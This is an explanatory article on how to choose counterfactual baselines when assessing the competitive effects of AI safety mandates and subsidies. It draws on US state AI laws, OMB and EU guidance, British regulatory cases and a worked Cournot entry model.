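# Counterfactual baselines for judging the competitive effects of AI safety mandates and subsidies

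## What a counterfactual baseline is and why safety rules make it hard to set

A counterfactual baseline is a description of how a market would look if a government had not adopted a particular measure. Competition authorities, courts and trade bodies rely on such baselines to judge the effects of rules, mergers and subsidies. Suppose that, to make AI safer, a government requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, or pays part of the cost of testing. Over the next two years, prices change, one developer closes and another doubles its share of sales. Anyone assessing the measure must then estimate how much of this it caused.

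### With and without, before and after

The effect of a measure is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with the measure in place (the price, output or number of firms, for example) and Y(0) is the same outcome without it, in the same market at the same date. Only one of the two ever happens. Once a rule is in force, analysts can observe Y(1), but they have to estimate Y(0), the baseline, from a model or a similar market.

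A market's own past can be a misleading baseline, even though the figures are readily available, because prices also change for reasons unrelated to the rule. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million words of output in the month before a testing rule starts, and $6 a year later. In a before-and-after comparison, the rule appears to have lowered the price by $4. But if cheaper chips and better algorithms would have brought the price down to $5 over that year anyway, the rule actually raised it by $1.

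AI prices fall so fast that a before-and-after comparison can hide a safety rule's effect on them. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large AI models, reported that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in roughly the 20 months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023. If the fall was steady, that is roughly 12% a month. At that rate, the decline would offset a 5% price increase caused by a rule in about twelve days.

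Companies can also respond to a law before it takes effect, so the "before" period is not a clean baseline. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit three state safety laws on the day the Illinois House passed the third, before the governor had signed it. An assessor who measures the law's effects only from the day it takes effect would count that framework as part of the baseline without the law.

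### Fixed costs and costs per unit

A safety mandate is a legal duty on AI developers to test, audit, report or otherwise reduce risk. A cost-lowering subsidy is public money, computing time or a service that reduces what a developer pays, either for safety work or for production. The first step in assessing either measure is to establish which kind of cost it changes.

An audit is a fixed cost, meaning the developer pays the same amount however much it sells. If the audit costs $5 million, a firm that answers a billion queries a year pays half a cent per query, and a firm that answers ten million pays 50 cents. A filter that screens every answer for weapons instructions is a cost per unit, because it uses computing time on each answer. A cost per unit changes the cost of serving one more customer, so it directly affects prices, and economists call the share that reaches customers the pass-through.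 A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, but it affects whether a firm chooses to be in the market at all.

Some real duties fit neither category neatly. New York's frontier AI law charges large developers a pro rata share of the cost of supervising them. If the supervising office costs $12 million a year (an invented figure) and six developers split it equally, each pays $2 million. If two leave, the other four pay $3 million each. A firm's burden therefore depends on how many rivals it has, and the number of rivals is one of the things the assessor is trying to explain. Testing can also delay a release. If a developer with a six-month lead has to hold a model back for two months, it loses a third of its lead unless its rivals face the same delay.

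### Competitive intensity is partly a product of the rules

Competitive intensity is how strongly rivals constrain one another. It depends on how many rivals there are, how similar their products are and how they behave, so counting firms alone can mislead. Two firms that sell interchangeable products and undercut each other at every chance may keep prices lower than five firms whose customers find it hard to switch.

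Most assessments take the observed number of firms and the intensity of competition as given, then ask what a change in costs would do. This can go badly wrong with safety measures. Suppose four developers sell similar models at $10 a unit, and a new audit duty costs each of them $50 million a year. The weakest cannot cover it and leaves, and the other three settle at $11. An assessor who then counts three developers and asks what they would charge without the audit duty will still get $11, because a fixed cost does not change the most profitable price for each remaining firm. The assessor will report that the mandate had no effect on prices, when it raised them by $1 by forcing one developer out.

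The assessor made a fixed-structure comparison, which lets costs change but holds the number of firms and their way of competing constant. A free-entry comparison also lets firms enter or leave in response to the measure. A fixed-structure comparison can also mislead about subsidies, because public money that pays for audits may bring in a fifth developer and push prices down even though no unit has become cheaper to produce. The free-entry comparison does not always give the larger effect. If the fourth developer was about to run out of money anyway, the mandate only made it exit sooner, and the true effect may be that prices are $11 instead of $10 for a few months.

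So the assessor cannot assume that today's intensity would be the same without the measure, because the measure causes some of it.

### The frontier AI market

Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as the firms at the frontier. According to the paper, developers such as Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen, whose models anyone can download, match the frontier of about six months earlier at a fraction of the training cost.

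Training a leading model is very expensive, but using it to answer one more question is cheap. Goldstein and Salib illustrate the well-known problem this creates with a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone builds a second factory, the two undercut each other until balls sell for the cost of making one more, and neither owner recovers the cost of the building. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra saw a similar situation in AI. Users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models would have preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time, so the products were close substitutes, and many observers thought prices barely covered variable costs.

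A firm that earns nothing above its running costs has no margin to pay for an audit required by a safety mandate, so its investors pay, hoping for profits later. Whether the mandate drives the firm out of business therefore depends on what investors expect the market to look like in several years, and price series do not contain those expectations.

The AI market also changes too quickly for its past structure to serve as a baseline. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI. By November 2024, they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had gone from its founding to the top three in 17 months. An analyst who used the 2023 market as the baseline would have credited any rule adopted in between with new entry that the rule probably did not cause.

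Economists and lawyers also disagree about how the market would develop if governments did nothing. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Goldstein and Salib reply that fast followers will keep turning each advance into a commodity. This dispute affects the estimate of Y(0). If Narechania and Sitaraman are right, a small developer that closes after a mandate would probably have closed eventually anyway, but if Goldstein and Salib are right, something else must explain the closure, possibly the mandate.

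### The rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the template for American law in this field, in September 2025. The National Law Review gives its starting date as January 1, 2026, with some provisions starting a year later. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets one threshold for computing and another for revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. "Large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every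 year, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 imposes a mandate that adds to some developers' fixed costs, though it contains no safety standard that a model has to pass and no compulsory audit. It also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing facility. If California builds the facility, the statute will have produced a subsidy that lowers fixed costs for other developers, and anyone assessing "the effect of SB 53" will have to say whether they mean the mandate or the subsidy.

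It is unclear how many companies the law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also states that no existing model had reached 10^26 operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contradicts the second point, reporting that as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above that threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Epoch's figures are estimates, so three may well be too low. Mondaq cites projections that the number of such models will grow to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Until the list of covered firms is settled, an assessor cannot say with confidence which developers the rule affected.

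The legislature also noted in SB 53's findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which makes the law's effect smaller. For a developer that would have written a framework anyway, the effect is limited to the changes the law requires to the document it had planned and the loss of the freedom to drop it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The thresholds are the same as California's, at 10^26 operations and $500 million. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds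 a filing duty and shared supervision costs for large developers. Older commentary may list outdated penalties, because the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois went further. On July 6, 2026, its governor signed the first law in the United States to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. This requirement is the clearest case so far of a fixed compliance cost. California may follow. On November 18, 2026, it published recommendations for further legislation, which include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader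 With Framework*.

The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models than the American laws do. According to CSIS, developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model reaches 10^25 operations, or the European AI Office designates a smaller one, its developer must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The European tiers depend on computing power and designation, while the American ones also depend on revenue, so a laboratory with a very large model and hardly any sales would face the heavier duties in Europe but not in California.

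SB 53 alone is unlikely to push a company with $500 million in revenue out of the market. Publishing documents is cheap at that scale, and Brookings gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue at the threshold. Annual audits, the European duties on laboratories with little income, and the thresholds are more likely to affect the number of competitors. Brookings reports a worry that developers will train just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold. A developer that does so does not count as an exit, even though it competes less hard than it would have without the rule.

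### Harm to a competitor and harm to competition

When a mandate causes a developer to close, it harms a competitor. Harm to competition means a worse result for the people who deal with the market. Goldstein and Salib describe the harms of market power as prices that are too high or quality that is too low, and customers, workers and other firms can all suffer them. Either harm can occur without the other. If the developer that closed sold a close substitute for three other models, its customers may switch within a day and pay the same. If all four developers survive the mandate but stop undercutting one another, customers are harmed even though no competitor is.

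Comparison with the baseline shows which of these happened, because both are differences from the world without the measure. The baseline also has to cover more than this year's prices. Goldstein and Salib argue that a little market power can pay for innovation, so a measure that lowers prices now by squeezing profits might leave customers with worse models later. The California legislature found that greater transparency can advance competition, so an assessor needs to test whether a safety mandate reduces it.

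The safety benefit should be counted separately from market outcomes. SB 53 addresses the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and most of the people it protects will never have bought anything from the developer. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also present the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and the value of that evidence depends on decisions that nobody has yet made. Prices and market shares don't capture these benefits, though they do reflect the safety that customers want for themselves, as when a hospital pays more for a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes. That gain in quality is a market outcome, so an assessor who has counted it as one must not count it again as a safety benefit.

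## Choosing what the world without the measure looks like

Two assessors can agree on every fact about a safety rule and still report very different effects, because one compares it with a market that has no rules and the other with a market in which developers would have done much of the same testing anyway. There are four main baselines, each suited to a different question.

### Four candidate baselines

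An assessor who uses no rule at all as the baseline measures the whole burden of a policy. This baseline suits a legislature that wants to know what its AI safety regime costs in total, or anyone judging the first rule in a new field. It is a poor choice for judging an amendment, because it attributes the effects of all earlier rules to the amendment.

The baseline of current law and practice is today's market, with its existing rules and business practices. Against this baseline, an assessor counts only what the new mandate or subsidy adds. The evidence is fairly easy to collect, since developers know what they spend on testing. But the comparison is reliable only if the measure takes effect quickly or the market changes slowly, and the AI market changes quickly.

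The expected future without the measure is a forecast of prices, firms, safety practice and other laws over the years the measure would operate. The definition of an effect requires this baseline, because Y(0) is the outcome at the same date as Y(1), not the outcome today. It should usually be the main baseline, but it is also the hardest to defend because it requires predicting both the technology and the politics.

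The last candidate is a rival measure that would otherwise pass, since governments often choose between two measures rather than between one measure and nothing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists at least three federal approaches under consideration in early June 2026: a White House executive order, a blueprint from OpenAI, and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. The executive order's own earlier draft was also a rival measure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, President Trump asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before a wider release. The earlier draft had 90 days. A developer that grants the full 30 days loses a month compared with no order, but gains two months compared with the draft.

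A rival measure is the right baseline only if it was likely to pass. Otherwise, any rule can seem to do little harm to competition when compared with a harsher one that nobody was going to adopt.

### What governments tell their analysts

US federal agencies analyze the costs and benefits of major rules under Circular A-4, a guide from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews those rules. OMB replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. The White House (2025) then ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version, and OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025).

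The switch between the 2003 and 2023 versions of OMB's *Circular A-4* makes only a limited difference to baselines. Hay and Xie (2023) compared the 2003 text with the draft of its replacement and found the same basic instruction in both, which is to forecast the world without the rule, allowing for changes in the market, in other regulations and in how far firms comply with existing ones. The 2023 version is no longer binding, but it is more explicit and still useful. *Circular A-4* (2023) describes the baseline as a forecast of the world without the rule, "including any expected changes to current conditions over time". If a harm would have grown worse, the forecast has to include the worsening, which can raise both the benefits and the costs of acting.

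Agencies often write a rule because Congress has ordered them to, so they have to decide whether the baseline includes the statute. OMB's general answer in 2023 was to leave it out for the first rule under a new statute, and so to count the effects of the statute along with those of the rule. OMB allowed a with-statute baseline in rare cases, where much of the rule only restates duties that would apply anyway or the agency has essentially no discretion. (The 2003 version has "pre-statute" and "post-statute" baselines. OMB changed the names because "pre" suggests a date in the past, and a baseline is a forecast.)

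Suppose Congress requires yearly audits that would cost each developer $30 million, and an agency then issues a rule that adds tests costing another $10 million. The rule costs each developer $40 million against the without-statute baseline and $10 million against the with-statute baseline. Both numbers are worth publishing because the agency can change only the $10 million, while developers and their customers bear the full $40 million.

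OMB's guidance tells agencies which discount rate to use but lets them choose their own forecasts of growth and technology. One agency could assume that AI prices will halve every year and another that they will hold steady, so their results would not be comparable. An analyst who wants a particular result can also make a rule look cheap by assuming that firms would have complied anyway, or expensive by assuming that they would have done nothing. Publishing results against several baselines at least lets readers see how much the results depend on that choice. If the question is whether small developers suffer, the baseline has to describe them separately rather than only forecast the average developer.

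Agencies have not always justified their baselines. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, graded how well federal agencies handled baselines between 2008 and 2010, and the average score was 2.4 out of 5. Of 72 rules, 15 had a baseline with no analysis or evidence behind it, and four more had an unclear baseline or none at all.

The European Union's approach is similar but allows slightly more room for pending laws. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) defines the baseline as a "no-policy-change" scenario that contains all relevant policies in force. Analysts may also include Commission proposals that the legislature has not yet adopted. OMB set a stricter test for the main baseline. An agency could include a proposed rule only if it was reasonably certain that the rule would become final first, though OMB encouraged agencies to explore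 less certain policies in a supplementary baseline.

The Commission, too, warns against using today's market as the baseline. In its example, a rule makes cars 10% more efficient while driving grows by 20%. Emissions end up about 8% higher than today, even though they are 10% lower than they would have been without the rule.

Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's impact assessments, has published cases in which departments chose the wrong baseline. Its *Counterfactuals* (2020) uses "do nothing" as the standard baseline and distinguishes it from the status quo. In one case, a department that wanted to add consumer protections to an energy-efficiency scheme compared the cost of the amended scheme with its own 2018 forecast. But the scheme had turned out cheaper than forecast, and in the comparison those savings offset most of the cost of the new protections. Correcting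 the baseline raised the estimated annual cost to business from £0.9 million to £56.0 million. Someone assessing AI policy could easily make the same mistake by comparing the actual cost of a new testing duty with a forecast made when computing was much more expensive.

When a measure is due to expire, analysts must decide whether the baseline assumes that it ends or continues. If a subsidy lapses in 2028 and a government proposes to renew it, "do nothing" strictly means no subsidy after 2028. The European Commission lets analysts assume that the existing policy continues, for example if an evaluation has found it effective. It advises against a no-policy baseline where politicians have clearly committed to continuing the policy in some form. The RPC also accepted a baseline that assumed continuation for limits on night flights at London's airports. The limits were about to expire, but nobody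 believed that the government would allow unrestricted night flying, so the real choice was between different limits.

### Firms that already do what the rule requires

A safety mandate costs a developer only the spending it adds, m − b, where m is what the developer spends under the mandate and b is what it would have spent on the same work without it. The cost to the industry is the sum of these differences. Most of the difficulty is in estimating b.

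The RPC tells departments to look at what businesses actually do, not to assume they do exactly what the law requires. One department wanted to shorten the minimum period for consulting workers about mass layoffs, and assumed that every employer consulted for exactly the minimum. Many were taking longer and would probably have continued to, so the change would have saved them less than the department thought. Some businesses do less than the law requires. If a new rule forces a business to comply with an old one it was breaking, the cost of catching up counts as a cost of the old rule.

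It is hard to forecast whether an AI developer would have kept up a voluntary practice without a mandate. The RPC usually assumes that firms stay at the level of compliance they have reached when the rule starts, and it asks for strong evidence from any department that expects a significant change. That assumption is sensible for tips in restaurants but less reliable for a company that is rapidly spending its investors' money. In a price war, when a developer most needs to save, it can drop a voluntary audit but not a compulsory one. So a mandate that costs almost nothing on its first day may affect competition later, when rivals would otherwise all have cut their safety spending.

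### Firms that comply before they have to

Firms also comply early because they expect a rule, as OpenAI seems to have done in Illinois. The assessor has to decide whether to count spending on early compliance as part of the baseline or as an effect of the rule.

If firms act only because a rule has been threatened, the RPC counts that action as a cost of regulation. It treats responses to an announcement the same way. For example, the British government gave itself the power to force renewable energy developers to offer local people a stake, intending this as a backstop for a voluntary scheme. The RPC agreed that the extra cost of joining the scheme was an effect of the law. It also admits that motives are often mixed. Employers who stopped keeping part of their workers' tips may have feared a law, their customers' reaction, or both, and separating the two may be impractical.

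Economists have estimated how likely firms thought one rule was to survive legal challenges. The Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, a federal rule for American power plants, became final in 2012. Plants had to comply by 2015, or by 2016 with an extension that regulators widely granted. Several states challenged the rule, and in 2015 the Supreme Court sent it back to the Environmental Protection Agency for a better justification but left it in force. Coal plant owners therefore had to decide whether to install expensive equipment, close, or wait, without knowing whether the rule would survive.

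*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2024) begins with a simple case. A coal-fired generating unit has expected future profits of $150 million, and a rule being challenged in court would require $200 million of equipment. The unit stays open without the rule and closes if the court upholds the rule before the owner decides. If the owner has to decide before the court does and thinks the rule has a 50% chance of surviving, the expected cost is $100 million, so the unit stays open. A unit with expected profits of only $50 million would close under the same uncertainty, because the expected cost is more than its profits, although it would have stayed open if the court had struck the rule down in time.

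In general, a firm stays in the market if V > pC, where V is its future profit without the rule, C is the cost of complying, and p is the probability it assigns to the rule taking effect. If C is $200 million and p is 50%, every firm with V below $100 million leaves, whatever the court later decides. An assessor who studies only the firms still open when enforcement begins will miss the ones that left.

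Nobody can observe p directly, and it is hard to infer from closures alone, since owners might close plants because they expect the rule or because closing is cheap. Gowrisankaran and colleagues separated the two by comparing plants subject to the federal rule with plants in states that had their own mercury standards, which faced little legal doubt. At the start of 2012, 8.6% of the generating units subject to the federal rule newly reported that they would retire by 2015, compared with 1.4% of those under state standards. The economists used such differences in exit rates, and a model of how the plants compete, to estimate that owners gave enforcement a 100% chance in 2012, 42.8% in 2014 and almost 100% in 2015. These estimates depend on the model. Some state standards were weaker than the federal rule, so the economists let compliance costs differ between the two groups, at $312 million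 for a state standard and $883 million for the federal rule.

With such estimates, an assessor can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of doubt about whether it would be enforced. To isolate the doubt, the economists compared two worlds with the same average chance of enforcement, about 79%. In one, the government decided in 2012 whether to enforce the rule, and in the other it decided in 2016. Early certainty raised the owners' expected profits by $1.39 billion, but fewer plants closed, and the additional pollution did between $652 million and $1.776 billion of damage. Many plants were already close to closing, like the $50 million unit in the simple case, and the doubt led some of them to close.

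Even a rule that never takes full effect can change a market. Some plants installed mercury controls under an earlier federal rule, which the courts struck down in 2008.

State AI laws face a similar doubt. According to Mondaq's *New Executive AI Order Mandates Minimally Burdensome Approach By States* (2025), President Trump ordered a federal task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Illinois's yearly audits start in 2028. If a developer thinks in 2027 that the audit duty has an even chance of surviving, a $40 million audit affects its plans as much as a $20 million cost it was sure to pay. An assessor who measured the law's effect that year would need to know how likely developers thought the law was to survive before drawing any conclusion about 2028.

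### Rules from another jurisdiction

The third trap arises when firms already follow a rule because of a law somewhere else. British officials planned to put an international convention on ships' ballast water into domestic law. They estimated the cost to business at zero, since shipowners would have to follow the convention anyway to trade abroad. The RPC objected that shipowners were not acting voluntarily and that their costs should be counted. It asked for an artificial baseline in which the convention did not exist, and the estimated annual cost rose to £7.4 million.

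In another RPC case, the department used a baseline in which every other EU country adopted a set of aviation rules and Britain did not. This would have effectively grounded British aircraft, so the rules appeared to save business £9 billion. The RPC again wanted a baseline without the EU rules.

A developer that already evaluates its models for the EU's AI Act may find that a similar American duty adds little. The American legislature could then report a cost close to zero. But if the American duty had come first, the European one would have looked free. Suppose two states require the same $5 million report, and one report satisfies both. Given the other law, each law adds no cost, because repealing it alone would save nothing, but repealing both would save $5 million.

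In 2023, OMB handled related rules in sequence, generally putting the earlier rule in the baseline for the later one. That avoids counting the $5 million twice, but it assigns the whole cost to whichever government acted first. A decision about one law should use the cost that law adds, given the other laws. To assess how AI regulation as a whole has affected competition, an assessor needs the combined cost of all the laws.

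### A worked example with audits

The audit commitments that AI companies made in 2026 are not law, and they raise all of these problems. On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they committed to four layers of control, including an independent external auditor or evaluator. At a later meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

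In a hypothetical market of eight developers, six already buy a yearly outside audit for $30 million each. The government then requires all eight to buy a stricter audit, which costs each developer $40 million a year and replaces the old one. The eight now spend $320 million a year on audits, and the mandate's added cost depends on what they would have spent without it.

| Baseline | Audit spending without the mandate | Added cost | Who bears it |
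|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | $0 | $320 million | All eight pay $40 million more |
| Current practice | $180 million | $140 million | Six pay $10 million more, two pay $40 million more |
| Expected future, in which a seventh developer would have bought the $30 million audit | $210 million | $110 million | Seven pay $10 million more, one pays $40 million more |
| Rival law requiring the $30 million audit from all eight | $240 million | $80 million | All eight pay $10 million more |

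The last column matters more than the totals for judging effects on competition. If the baseline is a world with no audits, the mandate costs every developer the same amount, and a small developer's only disadvantage is having fewer sales to spread the $40 million over. If the baseline is current practice, the cost increase for the two unaudited developers is four times as large as their rivals', so an assessor should first check whether those two can survive it.

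The two developers would call this a disadvantage, while their rivals would say it makes competition fairer. Both have a point, because the two saved $30 million a year by going without an audit before the mandate, and afterward all eight pay the same. The assessor can use the baseline to show that the two have lost a cost advantage, but not to decide whether they deserved to keep it.

The choice of baseline also limits what the assessor can claim about safety. OMB told agencies to compare costs and benefits only when both are measured against the same baseline. If the mandate costs $140 million because six developers already had audits, its safety benefit is two new audits and six stricter ones. A government that reports that cost alongside a benefit of eight new audits is mixing two baselines.

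The Accord has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so in practice a compulsory audit might not replace the voluntary one. If the six had to pay for both, each would spend $40 million more, and the added cost compared with current practice would again be $320 million.

It is also unclear how voluntary the audits are. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Anthropic, OpenAI and other signers had already committed to independent evaluators. But the text they signed also raises the possibility of turning its recommendations into law. Suppose only two of the six developers in the example would have bought an audit without the prospect of a mandate. Under the RPC's approach, the other four audits are then a cost of the threatened mandate, which raises the added cost from $140 million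 to $260 million.

The governor of Illinois signed the audit law in July 2026, almost three months before the Accord. If companies agreed to audits in September partly because Illinois would require them from 2028, then the Accord is partly an effect of the Illinois law. OMB's guidance was to exclude from a rule's baseline any policy changes the rule caused. An assessor who counts the Accord audits as current practice may therefore understate the Illinois law's effect.

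The best evidence on this would be budgets, board papers and contracts with auditors from before the Illinois bill looked likely to pass. A company's later statements are less reliable, since by then it knows which answer helps it. Subsidy law addresses this by requiring applicants to describe their counterfactual in advance, and an assessor of a mandate could ask developers to do the same while the bill is still pending. The assessor would still need to check their answers against the documents, because a developer that wants to stop the bill has a reason to say it would never have bought an audit.

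## Calculating the effect when the measure changes the number of competitors

After choosing a baseline, an assessor still has to work out how many firms would be in the market with and without the measure. Economists often start with the Cournot model, in which firms sell identical products, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until customers buy the total. The model fits AI developers best when they have to commit to an amount of computing capacity before they know what price it will sell for.

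### The model and its baseline

Let the price be a − Q, where Q is the industry's total output and a is the price at which nobody would buy anything. Each unit costs c to produce, and each firm also pays a fixed cost F every year. A firm that produces q units while its rivals together produce R earns

(a − q − R − c)q − F

and does best by setting q = (a − c − R)/2. When n identical firms all do this, each produces (a − c)/(n + 1) units and the price is c + (a − c)/(n + 1). The margin on each unit happens to equal the number of units each firm sells, so each firm's profit is

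((a − c)/(n + 1))² − F.

The fixed cost F does not appear in the price formula, so it can change the price only by changing n, the number of firms. Firms enter as long as they can avoid a loss, so n is the largest whole number at which profit is not negative.

Suppose a − c = 60 and F = 81. With five firms, each sells 10 units at a price of c + 10 and earns 100 − 81 = 19. If a sixth firm entered, each would make 73.5 before the fixed cost of 81, so the sixth stays out. The baseline is therefore five firms and a price of c + 10.

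### A mandate that adds to fixed costs

Now a government requires a yearly audit that costs each firm 39, which raises F to 120. In a fixed-structure comparison, there are still five firms and the price is still c + 10, so each firm's profit falls from 19 to −20. The assessor would report that the mandate costs the industry 5 × 39 = 195 and costs customers nothing.

In a free-entry comparison, one of the five firms leaves because each is losing 20 a year. The price rises to c + 12, and each of the remaining four earns 144 − 120 = 24. Customers buy 48 units instead of 50. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, is Q²/2 in this model, so it falls by 98, from 1,250 to 1,152. Total profit rises from 95 to 96.

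The fixed-structure comparison is wrong about who bears the cost, and it gets the sign of the effect on surviving firms wrong. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, found that a static analysis of clean-air rules for American cement makers makes the same error about existing firms.

The price rises in steps as the cost of the mandate increases. If the audit costs 19 or less, all five firms stay and the fixed-structure comparison is correct. If it costs more than 19 and up to 63, one firm leaves and the price goes to c + 12, whether the audit costs 20 or 60. An assessor therefore needs a precise cost estimate only near one of these thresholds, where a small error can change the predicted number of firms and the price. The thresholds are worth reporting along with the estimate. They also show that a cheap mandate can be attractive to the firms that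 survive it. At a cost of 20, each survivor earns 43, more than twice what it earned before.

The free-entry result can take years to appear. Suppose the firms have already spent 60 of the original 81 in fixed costs on training a model. A firm deciding whether to close now compares the 100 it makes from sales with the other 21 in fixed costs plus 39 for the audit, so it stays. When it decides whether to train the next model, it faces the full 120 and may leave. Until then the price remains c + 10, so an assessor who studies the first year will find no price effect and may wrongly conclude that there won't be one.

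In a growing market, the competitor lost to a mandate may be a firm that never entered. Suppose demand grows with or without the mandate, so that a − c is 70 by the time the audits begin. Without the mandate, a sixth firm would have entered and the price would have stayed at c + 10. With the mandate, five firms remain and the price is c + 11.67, so customers pay 1.67 more per unit. An assessor who looks only for closures would miss this increase, because no firm closes and the number of firms is the same before and after the mandate.

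### A subsidy that lowers the cost of each unit

Instead of requiring audits, suppose the government pays firms 6 for every unit they sell, perhaps as free computing time. With five firms, each sells 11 units and the price falls from c + 10 to c + 5. Customers get 5 of the 6, a pass-through of 83%. (In general, with n firms and no entry, the pass-through in this model is n/(n + 1).)

At that price each firm earns 40, which is enough to attract a sixth. With six firms the price is c + 3.43 and each earns 7.90. The price has now fallen by 6.57, so the pass-through is 110%. Customers gain more than the subsidy per unit because the new firm also reduces every firm's margin.

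The 110% figure depends on the number of firms being a whole number. A subsidy slightly below 3 per unit attracts no new firm, and its pass-through is 83%. A subsidy of exactly 3 attracts a sixth firm and lowers the price by 4, a pass-through of 133%. If the number of firms could vary continuously, each firm's margin would equal the square root of F whatever the subsidy, and the pass-through would be exactly 100%. An assessor can be fairly confident that entry raises the pass-through of a per-unit subsidy in this model, but 110% is not a general estimate.

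The shape of demand and competition among suppliers also matter. Peitz and Reisinger (2009), in *Indirect Taxation in Vertical Oligopoly*, studied taxes on a product whose makers buy from a few suppliers. They found that when firms can enter and leave, prices are more likely to rise by more than the tax, and to exceed it by a larger margin, than when suppliers are competitive. This may apply to AI developers, who buy their chips from very few companies.

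### Combining the two measures

Governments often adopt mandates and subsidies together, as California did when it put reporting duties and plans for public computing into one statute. If the government requires the audit and also pays the subsidy, each of five firms earns 121 − 120 = 1, which is just enough to keep the fifth in business. The price is then c + 5.

| Measures in force | Firms | Price | Profit per firm |
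|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | c + 10 | 19 |
| Mandate only | 4 | c + 12 | 24 |
| Subsidy only | 6 | c + 3.43 | 7.90 |
| Both | 5 | c + 5 | 1 |

If the baseline includes the mandate, the subsidy lowers the price by 7, from c + 12 to c + 5. If it does not, the subsidy lowers the price by 6.57, from c + 10 to c + 3.43. The mandate's effect also depends on the baseline. It raises the price by 2 without the subsidy and by 1.57 with it.

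The subsidy attracts one new firm with or without the mandate, but a new firm lowers the price more when there are fewer rivals. Under the mandate, the subsidy lowers the price by 4.8 with four firms in the market, and the arrival of a fifth lowers it by another 2.2. Without the mandate, the subsidy lowers the price by 5 with five firms, and the arrival of a sixth lowers it by only another 1.57.

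An assessor who assumed five firms throughout would calculate the combined effect exactly, because the mandate drives out one firm and the subsidy attracts one. But the assessor would get both separate effects wrong, reporting 0 for the mandate and a fall of 5 for the subsidy. A model that correctly predicts a whole package's effect can therefore still be useless for deciding which part to keep.

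The combined result is also sensitive to small changes in the cost of the audit. If the audit cost 41 instead of 39, the fifth firm would lose 1 by entering, so it would stay out. The price with both measures would then be c + 7.2, and the subsidy's effect on top of the mandate would be 4.8 instead of 7.

### Reporting effects that depend on the order

Pollution regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024) tells its analysts that there is "no theoretically correct order" for assessing policies adopted at the same time. They should choose a reasonable order, explain it, and say which rules are in the baseline. If the order makes a large difference, they can repeat the analysis in another order. When one rule has several distinct provisions, they should assess them both separately and together.

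The EPA issued a rule on sulfur dioxide from power plants on March 10, 2005, and a rule on mercury from coal plants five days later. The equipment that removes sulfur dioxide also removes some mercury. Because the sulfur rule was already final, the analysts included that mercury reduction in the baseline for the mercury rule, which made the mercury rule appear to achieve much less.

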